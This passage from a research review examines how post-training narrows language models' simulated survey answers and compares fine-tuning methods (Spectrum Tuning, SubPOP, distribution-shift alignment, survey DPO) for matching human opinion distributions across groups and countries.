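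Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested sampling without requiring any knowledge about people. Their prompts stated the distribution, for example 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one draw at a time. They ran each prompt 200 times on successive versions of OLMo 2, whose developers publish every training stage. The average total variation distance from the stated distributions rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

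Jang and colleagues also scaled the weight change between base model and assistant up and down, and the error rose and fell with it. Training a Qwen base model further on trillions of tokens of other text did not raise the error in this way. Something about learning to follow instructions, rather than extra training in itself, makes a model settle on one answer. In Ziaei's comparison of training stages, the main loss of spread also occurred during SFT. Yet even the base models failed when the target had five options with unequal shares.

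*SimBench* (2025) compared 13 base models with their assistant versions and found that post-training improved predictions where people largely agree and worsened them where people disagree, as they do on contested values. The problem does not seem to be fading with newer models, since *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the gap between base models and assistants grew from one Qwen generation to the next.

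### Training for the whole spread of answers

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy is a different kind of post-training called Spectrum Tuning. Each training example begins with a task description, followed by a series of questions and answers from the same person or source in random order. The model learns only from its predictions of the answers. For the first answer, it has only the description to guide it, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often each answer usually occurs. For each later answer, it does best by adjusting to the answers it has already seen. Training passes over the data only once, which limits memorisation that can otherwise lead the model to predict a single answer confidently instead of a distribution.

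To test distributional alignment, the researchers gave the models a description and a question, without examples, and compared the models' answer probabilities with the real share of each answer. They used seven datasets that were not used in training. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 is a perfect match) for one of them, GlobalOpinionQA.

| Model | Base | Assistant | Spectrum-tuned |
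|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across the three models and seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning matched the human or target distribution better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. The assistants did worse than their base models in 20 of the 21. The exception was an artificial task about drawing balls from an urn.

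The gains over base models are modest, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the harm of ordinary post-training. The comparison also somewhat favors base models, because it ignores any probability a model gives to text other than valid answers. Base models put about half of their probability on such text, while spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% on valid answers. But on standard tests of ability, spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models and worse than ordinary assistants.

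When Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to models already trained as assistants, instead of to base models, the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level it reached from a base model. Like the recognition repair, this result suggests that ordinary post-training hides a model's information about the spread of answers rather than erasing it.

### Holding expressed views near a chosen distribution

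Dierking and colleagues' *stance-distribution matching* keeps the reward but adds the second penalty described in the theory section. The developer first chooses a dimension and the target share of answers at each point of a seven-point scale between its poles. During training, one language model picks out the prompts that people at opposite poles would answer differently, and another places each answer on the scale.

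An answer then receives a bonus equal to the logarithm of the ratio between its position's target share and that position's share of recent answers. If the target for the far end is 25% and only 5% of recent answers were there, an answer there gains 1.6 points. If a position has a target of 8% but makes up 40% of recent answers, an answer there loses 1.6 points.

The researchers tested this in two training runs with a Llama 3 model. In the first, they rewarded answers that favored competition and success while setting a target distribution for views on hierarchy. The default probability of the rewarded answers rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, they rewarded answers that favored indulgence and set a target distribution for individualism. The probability of the rewarded answers rose from 82% to 91%, but the divergence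 from the individualism target fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the two aims conflicted.

The method can slow or reverse collapse on one dimension while training proceeds on another. It does not yet reproduce a value distribution as a pollster would need, because the target applies to all relevant prompts pooled together. A model could always side with the boss in questions about work, always side with equality in questions about school, and still meet the target. The same kind of automated judge both supplied the bonus and measured the result, and the runs did not test whether the model stayed steerable.

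Developers also have to choose the target distribution. In these runs, the researchers used symmetrical splits between the two poles, with no neutral answers, and did not base them on a survey. A simulated poll can take its target from the population being polled, but a general assistant has no such population. Americans and Russians, for example, differ so widely on whether a strong economy matters more than a good democracy that a single worldwide target would misrepresent at least one group. An even split risks false balance. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice to the developer and treat how to make it as an open question. Control over the target would give a company direct influence over how often millions of users encounter each side of a dispute, which is a reason to publish the target.

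### How much of the prompting gap comes from post-training

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three pairs of base models and assistants answer 59 Pew questions about the economy in their own words, as members of six groups or with no group named, and sorted the answers into the survey's options. The average error (W1) was 0.415 to 0.457 for the base models and 0.573 to 0.703 for the assistants, compared with 0.582 for uniform guessing. The base models' error was 28% to 35% lower than the assistants'. As a rough estimate, post-training accounts for about a third of an assistant's error on this test, and the rest was present before it.

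Post-training accounts for a larger share of the error when the error is measured from token probabilities. In the GlobalOpinionQA table above, the base model's divergence is about a third lower than the assistant's for Llama and about two thirds lower for Gemma and Qwen. These figures are only a rough guide, since errors from different sources need not add up, and Grief-Albert and colleagues had to prompt the two kinds of model differently. The share also depends on the task, as the assistants generally did better than the base models when asked for percentages instead of individual answers.

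Most of the error that post-training adds is overconfidence, which is simple to correct. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared base models and assistants on OpinionQA. The assistants reacted more strongly to personas but were worse simulators in six of eight comparisons. Fitting a single temperature for each model to human answers removed nearly all of that disadvantage.

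Adjusting the temperature cannot change which of two groups a model predicts is more likely to give an answer, and the models still made errors in these predictions. Base models got the direction of the difference between groups right 54% to 70% of the time, and assistants 57% to 70%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. Post-training made a significant difference only in Llama 3.1, where it improved accuracy.

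Grief-Albert and colleagues attribute more of the errors about groups to post-training. Their base models shrank the real distances between groups to about 70% of their size, while the assistants doubled them and were less accurate about which groups lie far apart. This evidence comes from six groups, several defined by politics. Together with Zhou and colleagues' result, it suggests that post-training exaggerates group differences whose direction the base model often already had wrong. Removing the effects of post-training would restore much of the missing disagreement but would not correct those mistakes. Whether the same holds for the largest commercial models is unknown, because their developers do not release the base versions.

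## Experiments that fine-tune on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey answers can directly correct a model's mistakes about which groups hold which views, because the training examples record how each group answered. Most experiments hold back some questions, groups or countries during training, then compare the fine-tuned model with a prompted one on those.

### From value profiles to answer shares

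*From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt at this kind of fine-tuning, called the *Value Injection Method*. The method represents a population by ten scores from 1 to 6, which show how much its members care, on average, about basic values such as security and tradition. The researchers took 128 of these profiles from the European Social Survey, 28 for countries and 100 for clusters of respondents with similar values. For each profile, they trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two tasks.

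Both tasks use a collection of arguments labeled with the values they express. In *argument generation*, the model learns to write "I would say" before an argument only if the population's score reaches a threshold on every value the argument expresses, and "I would not say" otherwise. In *question answering*, the model learns to rate an argument on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". If the population scores 5.2 on the relevant value, the training answer is 5 four times out of five and 6 otherwise.

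On a standard values questionnaire, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the trained copies had a mean squared error of 0.034. ChatGPT had an error of 0.146 and untrained LLaMA 0.189 when the prompt contained the profile and a definition of each value. The typical error was about 18% of the scale for the trained copies, 38% for ChatGPT and 43% for LLaMA. On specific issues such as politics and religion, the gap was smaller, with a mean squared error of 0.099 for the trained copies and 0.137 for the best prompt.

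Most of the gain on the questionnaire came from training on question answering. Training on that task alone gave an error of 0.053, while training on argument generation alone gave 0.182, hardly better than prompting. Question answering uses the same six answer options as the questionnaire, so practice with the format may explain part of the difference.

The method also trains the model to match only averages. Kang and colleagues call the ten scores a value distribution, but the scores don't show how much people disagree. If half a population scored 1 on a value and the other half scored 6, the average would be 3.5, and the model would learn to answer 3 half the time and 4 the other half.

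Suh and colleagues trained directly on answer shares, the proportion of a group that chose each answer. Of the 3,362 questions in their dataset, SubPOP, 3,229 come from Pew's panel and are used for training, while 133 come from the General Social Survey and are held back for testing. The dataset covers 22 groups, each sharing one trait such as a region, religion or political party, which gives about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer shares. The researchers excluded the polls behind OpinionQA so they could also test on those, and screened for questions that appeared in both sets.

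The prompt presents the group as a survey question that the person has already answered. For example, it contains a question about which part of the United States the person lives in, the answer "South", and then the target question with lettered options. Training lowers the forward KL divergence between the group's actual distribution of answers and the model's probabilities for the letters. Each group supplies the same number of examples, so large groups don't dominate training.

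### How much of the gap training closes

The table gives W1 for three of the four models that Suh and colleagues trained. All of them were base models.

| | Llama 2 7B, OpinionQA | Mistral 7B, OpinionQA | Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | Llama 3 70B, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best description of the group | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.138 | 0.160 |
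| Group's answers to five similar questions | 0.186 | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| After training | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Second human sample | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training reduces Llama 3 70B's distance above the human floor on OpinionQA from 0.107 with the best prompt to 0.063, or by about 41%. The model is still three times as far from the recorded answers as a second human sample would be. On the General Social Survey, training removes about half of the excess distance. Mistral 7B nearly matches Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size, on OpinionQA after training, but it still does worse on the General Social Survey, at 0.115.

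The advantage of training on full answer shares also carried over to the General Social Survey. For Llama 2 7B, W1 was 0.121 with full shares and 0.178 when the training data kept only each group's most common answer. Repeating answers in proportion to their frequency came close, at 0.123, but required 100 times as many examples.

One of the prompt baselines may be too weak. Adding the group's answers to five similar questions made Llama 3 70B's predictions worse, whereas other researchers have found that including real answers in the prompt helps. Suh and colleagues suspect the prompt's format is the cause, because it required a base model to write its prediction as structured data.

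They also tested an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, which learns from what people write instead of how they answer surveys. It trains six models on text from different communities and has each model write a comment on the question. An assistant model then picks the comment that best fits the group and uses it to predict the group's answers. Modular Pluralism got the group's most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for prompting, but its W1 on OpinionQA was 0.285, much worse than uniform guessing.

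### Stronger prompts as competitors

The measured benefit of training depends heavily on the prompt it is compared with. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared training with several prompts in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments on national samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, participants read one of several texts, called conditions, and then answer the same questions. The researchers trained models on individual answers from 170 experiments and tested them on the other 40.

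Accuracy is again 100% minus the average gap between the predicted and real answers, as a share of the scale.

| 40 unseen experiments | W1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, plain prompt | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning before it answers | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o, five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
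| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained with DPO | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Second human sample | 0.125 | n/a |

Training removes about two thirds of the distance above the human floor when compared with a plain prompt for the same model. It removes 37% when compared with a prompt that has the model reason first, and 28% when compared with GPT-4o given five example answers. A researcher could therefore get much of the apparent benefit of training from a better prompt.

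Training on answers also lowered individual accuracy, as expected when the spread of answers is more realistic. DPO, which trained the model to prefer a person's real answer over a different answer from someone with another profile, gave the highest individual accuracy but a worse distribution than GPT-4o's. Which method is better depends on whether the user wants to predict individuals or the whole population.

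GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these training experiments include none of the leading models of late 2026. The closest comparison is in Park and colleagues' interview study, where the trained Qwen3.5-27B matched slightly more answers than a prompted Claude Opus 5.5, but only after seeing other participants' answers to the same questions. It is therefore still unclear how well survey training compares with prompting the best current models on new questions.

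### New groups, questions and countries

Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved predictions on new questions for all 22 groups in the training data. For Llama 2 7B, it closed 38% to 54% of the gap between the prompted model and the human floor. For groups left out of the training data, it closed 43% of the gap on average. The gap shrank by 38% to 55% for each age group, even though the training data included no groups defined by age. The smallest improvement, 28%, was for people whose recorded race was "other", a label that covers many different backgrounds and so carries little information about how they would answer.

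Fine-tuning on survey answers also undid much of the damage that post-training does to an assistant's answer probabilities. On OpinionQA, it brought the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 0.308 to 0.109, close to the fine-tuned base model's 0.106. The chat model recovered less fully on the General Social Survey, which another institution runs, reaching 0.148 compared with the base model's 0.121.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied the same kind of training to whole countries. They trained seven open models on 150 World Values Survey questions from 46 countries, then tested them on new countries, new questions, or both. The table shows the results for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B, with W1 divided by the length of the scale. The last column is a control in which the researchers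 replaced the country in the prompt with a random one.

| Test | Prompted | Trained | Trained, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, new African countries | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| Familiar questions, new middle-income countries | 0.145 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.130 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| New questions, new African countries | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
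| New questions, new middle-income countries | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

Training helped in every case, but new questions were harder than new countries. The gains also carried over to Pew's global surveys. The share of questions on which the model's top answer matched the country's rose from 47% to 56% for ten familiar countries and from 45% to 57% for the new middle-income countries.

Some of this transfer may come from the shared style of survey questions. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the trained Llama model lost about a fifth of its gain on a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. The model had apparently learned something about the usual order of survey answer options, as well as what people think. Pew's panel and the General Social Survey also both ask Americans multiple-choice questions, often about politics and society, so good transfer between them does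 not guarantee good transfer elsewhere. A model trained on SubPOP did poorly on a survey about diet, as a later section describes.

### Learning about a group or about surveys in general

Fine-tuning can bring a model's answers closer to every group's distribution without teaching it how the groups differ. The model may learn only that survey answers are usually spread over several options. It would then match both Democrats and Republicans better, even if it gave the same distribution for both.

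Suh and colleagues tested whether the model uses the group label by naming the wrong group in the prompt. If it does, its answers should match those of college graduates less well when the prompt names another level of education, and least well when that level is furthest from theirs. Llama 2 7B showed no such pattern before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did, even for four levels of education missing from the training data. It had therefore learned to use the label, although this test doesn't show how much of the overall improvement depends on it.

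When the prompt named a random country, about four fifths of the reduction in W1 remained, averaged over the seven models. For new questions about African countries, Llama's W1 was almost the same with the right country (0.080) as with a random one (0.082). Training made the models more responsive to the country in the prompt, especially on familiar questions, but most of the improvement came from better answers in general. The trained models' answers still varied less from country to country than people's do. Training is therefore likely to help much less with comparing countries than the average W1 suggests.

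Training a model on one group's answers can also shift its answers for groups that don't share that group's views. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education, on a single World Values Survey question about the importance of God. To correct each of two models only where it was most wrong, they picked the five personas with the largest reliable errors and trained an adapter on those groups' answers to questions unrelated to religion.

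For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, all five personas were American. Before training, the model chose 5 in 90% of its answers as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, while 37% of the real men chose 10, the highest score. Training reduced W1 by an average of 16.8% across the five personas. But it also raised the model's answers for other countries, including China, where 52% of respondents chose the lowest score. W1 rose by an average of 50.2% for Chinese personas, while it fell by 10.4% for Slovak personas, whose real counterparts answer more like Americans. After training, the five personas the model matched worst were all older Chinese people. The average change across all personas outside the target group was not statistically significant, so reporting only this average would have hidden the worse match for Chinese personas.

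The same fine-tuning failed on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model whose five worst personas were all Chinese. Their average distance rose by 13.9%. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model's small size and earlier preference training may have prevented it from learning, but they did not test these explanations separately.

A simpler explanation for the spillover lies in the training data. Bielik's examples all came from Americans, so nothing in them indicated that people from another country should answer differently. The researchers also trained on each group's most common answer, and models trained on this kind of label did little better than uniform guessing in the SubPOP experiments. Training on the full answer shares of many groups should reduce both problems. The study tested only one question, so it cannot show how often this kind of harm occurs on other topics.

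### When some real answers already exist

A pollster who has surveyed a few hundred people could train a model on their answers or simply report those answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, included reporting the answers as a baseline. They took 20 questions from each of five surveys, drew a small random sample of respondents, and tried to predict how each demographic group had answered in the full survey. The table gives the average W1, in answer steps.

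| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| The small sample itself, without a model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Ordinary survey fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Ordinary fine-tuning does much better than prompting, but it barely improves on the sample used to train the model, and for Llama 3 it does slightly worse than that sample. A study that compared fine-tuning only with prompting would greatly overstate its value to this pollster.

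*Distribution Shift Alignment* adds a second training stage that uses information from large groups to help predict the answers of small ones. Suppose that, across many pairs of groups that differ only in where they live, people in cities tend to answer about half a step higher on the answer scale than people in the countryside. If the sample contains few young urban graduates, their recorded answers will be noisy. The method takes the model's prediction for young rural graduates, shifts it by the usual difference, and trains the prediction for young urban graduates toward the result.

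This works only if a trait has roughly the same effect regardless of a person's other traits. If education moved opinion up among religious people and down among everyone else, averaging the two shifts would hide both. The method still beat the sample on all five surveys. It also improved on ordinary training in Cao and colleagues' tests on new countries and questions, though by a smaller margin. For Qwen3 32B, W1 fell from 0.067 to 0.061.

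Huang and colleagues report that their method reaches a given accuracy with 53% to 69% less real data. The averages in the table suggest a smaller reduction. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so lowering W1 from 0.135 to 0.103 has the same effect as surveying about 1.7 times as many people. The method would therefore need 42% fewer respondents for the same accuracy. By the same calculation, the reduction is 38% for the smaller Qwen model and 30% for Llama. Some individual surveys do fall within the reported range.

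Answers to the same question under slightly different circumstances can be even more useful. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the conditions in their experiments and tested it on the rest, W1 fell from 0.219 to as little as 0.063. This is below the floor of 0.090, the W1 expected from a second human sample. A model can score below this floor because people often answer a question similarly whichever text they have read, and the answers from several conditions together contain less noise than those from one. However, the comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline of copying the answers from another condition. For new questions within the same experiments, W1 fell from 0.224 to 0.114, still above the floor of 0.086.

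Adding training data on other questions brings diminishing returns. In the SubPOP experiments, a quarter of the training data gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data as they had to reach a W1 of 0.07, which is still more than twice the human floor. They used 53 of Pew's polls, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so its panel alone would take about 66 years to supply that much data. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only 74 respondents and found that an ordinary adapter did no better than the best prompts.

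### Training on whole questionnaires

Most of these methods predict the answer to each question separately and so lose the correlations between answers. Huang, Li and Shao, who introduced Distribution Shift Alignment a year earlier, took up this problem in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026). They trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, on questionnaires about values and about teachers' confidence in their work.

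They compared three ways of training. The first teaches the model one question at a time. The second has it answer the questions in a fixed order, with the person's earlier answers in the prompt. The third combines two models, one trained on single questions and the other on whole questionnaires in random order. The questionnaire model writes 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person. The method then weights the questionnaires so that the overall answer shares match the single-question model's predictions. For example, if tradition is rated as important in too few questionnaires, those questionnaires count for more. The individual answers don't change, so each questionnaire remains as coherent as when the model wrote it.

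The table shows Qwen's results on the values questionnaire for new questions in new countries. The first two columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers. The last column gives the average error in *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, which is 1 when their answers agree perfectly.

| | Single answers | Combinations of related answers | Error in alpha |
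|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Trained on one question at a time | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| Trained on questions in a fixed order | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Combined method | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

Training on single questions halved the error in the answer shares but corrected little of the error in consistency. Training in a fixed order gave much better consistency but less accurate shares. The combined method matched the better of the two on each measure. It had the lowest error in consistency in all 12 combinations of model, survey and test, although training in a fixed order gave slightly better shares in one of them.

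Learning the links between answers also seems to require less data than learning the shares. With 1,000 training respondents instead of 28,268, the combined method had an error in alpha of 0.066 on new questions in familiar countries, compared with 0.406 for single-question training. But it needs each respondent's complete record of answers, whereas training on SubPOP needs only each group's answer shares.

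## Measurements of what fine-tuned models lose

Most experiments in the previous section judged fine-tuning by how closely a model's answers matched the share of people who chose each answer to a question. A model can improve on this measure even as its answers become too uniform or lose the correlations across questions found in human answers. Ziaei measured the spread of answers in models trained on the World Values Survey, and Williams and colleagues measured the correlations between answers in a model trained on Reddit posts. Both found serious losses, but neither shows that every kind of survey fine-tuning has the same effect.

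### Spread after each stage of training

Ziaei took 21 survey questions from 12 countries, trained models on 15 of them and tested the models on the other six. The test questions ask how important family is, whether men make better political leaders than women, how much confidence people have in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. Each of the 10,000 test items pairs one question with the persona of a real respondent, and the model answers with a single number. W1 and the spread ratio are calculated for each question in each country and then averaged, so they capture disagreement within countries.

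The main comparison follows one model through its training, from the base model Llama 3.1 70B to Tulu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from it. The institute released a copy after every training stage, and Ziaei trained the preference-tuned copy further on survey answers, using DPO. In each training pair, the preferred answer is the respondent's own and the rejected one is a different answer that someone else gave to the same question. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, went through four kinds of survey training.

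| Model | Exact matches | W1, in answer steps | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised instruction training | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Preference-trained Tulu 3, plus survey DPO | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, prompted | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
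| Qwen, plus training on individual survey answers | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, plus survey DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, plus a reward for exact matches | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, plus a reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

Supervised instruction training lowered the spread ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than one point. The two later stages of ordinary post-training changed little. Survey training then raised accuracy to 57.9%, the highest of the 16 models tested, but lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.50.

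Survey training did bring the overall distribution closer to the human one. W1 fell from 0.69 to 0.55 for Tulu and also fell for Qwen under both SFT and DPO. The models had often put their answers in the wrong part of the scale, and training corrected this. For example, the prompted Qwen matched only 9.9% of people's answers about homosexuality, while the copy trained on individual answers matched 60.6%. Training even raised the spread ratio on that question, from 0.68 to 0.75.

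The untuned base model had the lowest W1, at 0.52. Its lead over the survey-trained Tulu is too small to be reliable, since their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The base model also needed a different prompt because it can't follow a chat format. Still, a researcher who wanted only the shares of each answer would have gained nothing from the training between the two models.

The base model's wide spread also misrepresents human disagreement. These results use greedy decoding (temperature 0), so all the spread comes from differences between personas. Ziaei estimated from about 462,000 survey records that a predictor giving each persona's true average answer would have a spread ratio of 0.31. The base model's answers therefore vary between personas about four times as much as the average answers of the real people who match those personas.

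### Which countries lose the most

The base model had almost the same spread ratio in the five Western countries (1.21) as in the other seven (1.22). After instruction training, the ratio was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. After survey training, it was 0.76 and 0.33. The table shows the survey-trained model's ratios for some of these countries, along with the ratio that a predictor of each persona's average answer would have.

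| Survey-trained Tulu 3 | Exact matches | Spread ratio | Ratio when predicting persona averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model is more accurate at simulating Nigerians than Britons, but its answers for Nigerians hardly vary. Missing details in the personas can't fully explain this, because the Nigerian personas support almost three times as much spread as the model's answers show, so the model is ignoring differences between Nigerians that are stated in the prompt.

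Ziaei suggests that these countries appear less often in the base model's training text, but did not measure this. Rarer appearance in that text can't fully explain the gap between the two sets of countries, because the base model showed no such gap. The gap was also at most 0.08 for the untuned Qwen and every survey-trained version with a reported gap, and it disappeared after training on individual answers. The gap therefore depends on the model and its post-training, and survey training does not always widen it.

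The most extreme result came from a question asking whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10. The survey-trained Tulu predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the question was asked. This was correct for 79% of them, but the other 21% gave higher answers. Kenya's average was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. A researcher using the model to find where violence against women has public support would conclude that it has none in any of these countries.

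Ziaei argues that the model learned the socially desirable answer and that DPO reinforced it. However, GPT-4o also answered 1 every time without any survey training. The Qwen model trained with the same kind of survey pairs had a spread ratio of 1.02 on this question, so survey DPO doesn't always remove the disagreement. General post-training may have taught the larger models to give this answer before any survey training.

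### Attempts to restore the spread

Ziaei tested whether greedy decoding was narrowing the range of answers from the two models trained with survey DPO by raising the temperature from 0 to 1. Only 3.7% of Tulu's answers changed, and its spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen, 7.1% changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. W1 barely changed for either model.

These figures also show that the models are overconfident. If 3.7% of Tulu's draws differ from its top answer, it gives that answer an average probability of about 96%, but the answer matches the real person only 58% of the time. The probabilities are too concentrated, so greedy decoding isn't the main problem in these two models. Temperatures above 1 might spread the answers more, but Ziaei did not test them.

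Reinforcement learning didn't help either. The method was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One version, which gave 1 point for matching the respondent's answer and a penalty that grew with the size of the error, changed almost nothing. Ziaei's explanation is that similar people give different answers, so the reward doesn't push the model in a consistent direction. But the average reward still favors some answers over others, so the model may have needed more or stronger training.

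The other version rewarded each answer by dividing the share of people in the same country who gave it by the share who gave the most common answer. This reward doesn't teach a model to reproduce the distribution, although Ziaei describes it as shaped by the distribution. Suppose people's answers split 20/60/20. The three answers then earn 1/3, 1 and 1/3. A model that reproduces the split earns 0.73 on average, while one that always gives the middle answer earns 1. Training narrowed the model's answers accordingly, and the spread ratio fell to 0.21. The result is evidence against this reward, but a reward that favored answers the model gives too rarely could work differently.

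Ziaei recovered some of the spread by sending a random 5% of the questions to the untuned Qwen and the rest to the survey-trained Tulu. On 8,005 test items not used to choose the 5% figure, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and W1 fell from 0.54 to 0.51, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's spread ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

Some of that recovered spread may be noise, because the untuned Qwen is a poor predictor. A small change in answers can raise the ratio a lot, as the wife-beating question shows. If a model that always answers 1 switched 5% of its answers to 10, the standard deviation of all its answers would be 1.96, almost the same as the 1.99 for real Nigerians. The distribution would still be wrong, because it would contain no answers between 1 and 10.

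Ziaei also asked GPT-4o to state the probability of each answer and then drew answers from those probabilities. This raised its spread ratio from 0.61 to 1.34 and lowered W1 from 0.63 to 0.57. On the wife-beating question, the ratio rose from 0 to 1.02. But on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, it reached 2.02, so the model overstated disagreement. The test did not include the survey-trained models.

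### Why other studies found a better spread

These results seem to contradict Suh and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on surveys brings the model's whole distribution closer to the human one, but the studies differ in training and measurement. Suh and colleagues trained on the share of people who chose each answer and measured the probability the model assigned to each one. Ziaei trained on one person's answer at a time, or on pairs of answers, and counted the model's top answers in the main results.

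Training on individual answers doesn't have to reduce the spread. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small Gemma and Qwen models on individual answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Like Suh and colleagues, they read the probabilities of the answer options instead of taking the top answer.

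Their measure, the *collision ratio*, is the chance that two answers from the model agree, divided by the chance that two people from the same demographic group agree. A model whose answers vary as much as the group's has a ratio of 1. With the 10/40/40/10 split from the first section, two people agree 34% of the time, so a model that always gives the same answer has a ratio of 1/0.34, or about 2.9.

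Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on all the data, the medians for every model and survey were between 0.99 and 1.02. About 3,000 answers were enough to bring them within 10% of 1, although very small training sets sometimes made the variety worse. The answer shares also became more accurate, with the median total variation distance falling from 0.32–0.76 before training to 0.06–0.11 afterwards.

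However, Skobelev and colleagues tested the models on questions that were also in the training data. The median ratios were still close to 1 (1.03 to 1.08) for people whose answers the researchers hadn't used to train the models or monitor the training. The study therefore shows that a model can learn how much people disagree on a question from its training data, but not that it can predict disagreement on a new question, which is what Ziaei tested.

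The personas may also matter. Skobelev and colleagues described broad groups and tested only those with at least 60 respondents to a question, so the model could see the same prompt with many different answers during training. Ziaei's personas include an exact age, religion and several values, so few people share all of them. A model that sees only one answer for each prompt can become overconfident in that answer (see the theory section).

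Training on pairs is another cause of concentrated answers. Ziaei's DPO setting corresponds to β = 20 in the theory section, where a 55/45 preference turned an even split into 98/2. More data would not fix this. Skobelev and colleagues also distinguish error that shrinks with more data from error built into a preference objective, though they don't show how large the second kind is in practice. Ziaei built pairs using the method of Kolluri and colleagues, who found that DPO predicted individuals better, while training on answers matched the distribution better.

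Ziaei's Qwen results reverse part of that pattern. The copy trained on individual answers had a worse W1 (0.89) than the DPO copy (0.73), possibly because of greedy decoding. Training on individual answers should teach a model to spread its probabilities, but greedy decoding discards that spread by keeping only the top answer. Ziaei ran the temperature test only on the DPO models, so it doesn't show whether decoding explains the difference. Ziaei also argues that cross-entropy pulls a model toward the average answer for each persona, but squared error does that, not cross-entropy.

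An easy first test would be to compute the spread ratio from the answer probabilities of the Qwen copy trained on individual answers. If this ratio were near 1, greedy decoding would explain the low ratio measured from that model's answers. If it stayed near 0.68, the cause would be the training or the new questions.

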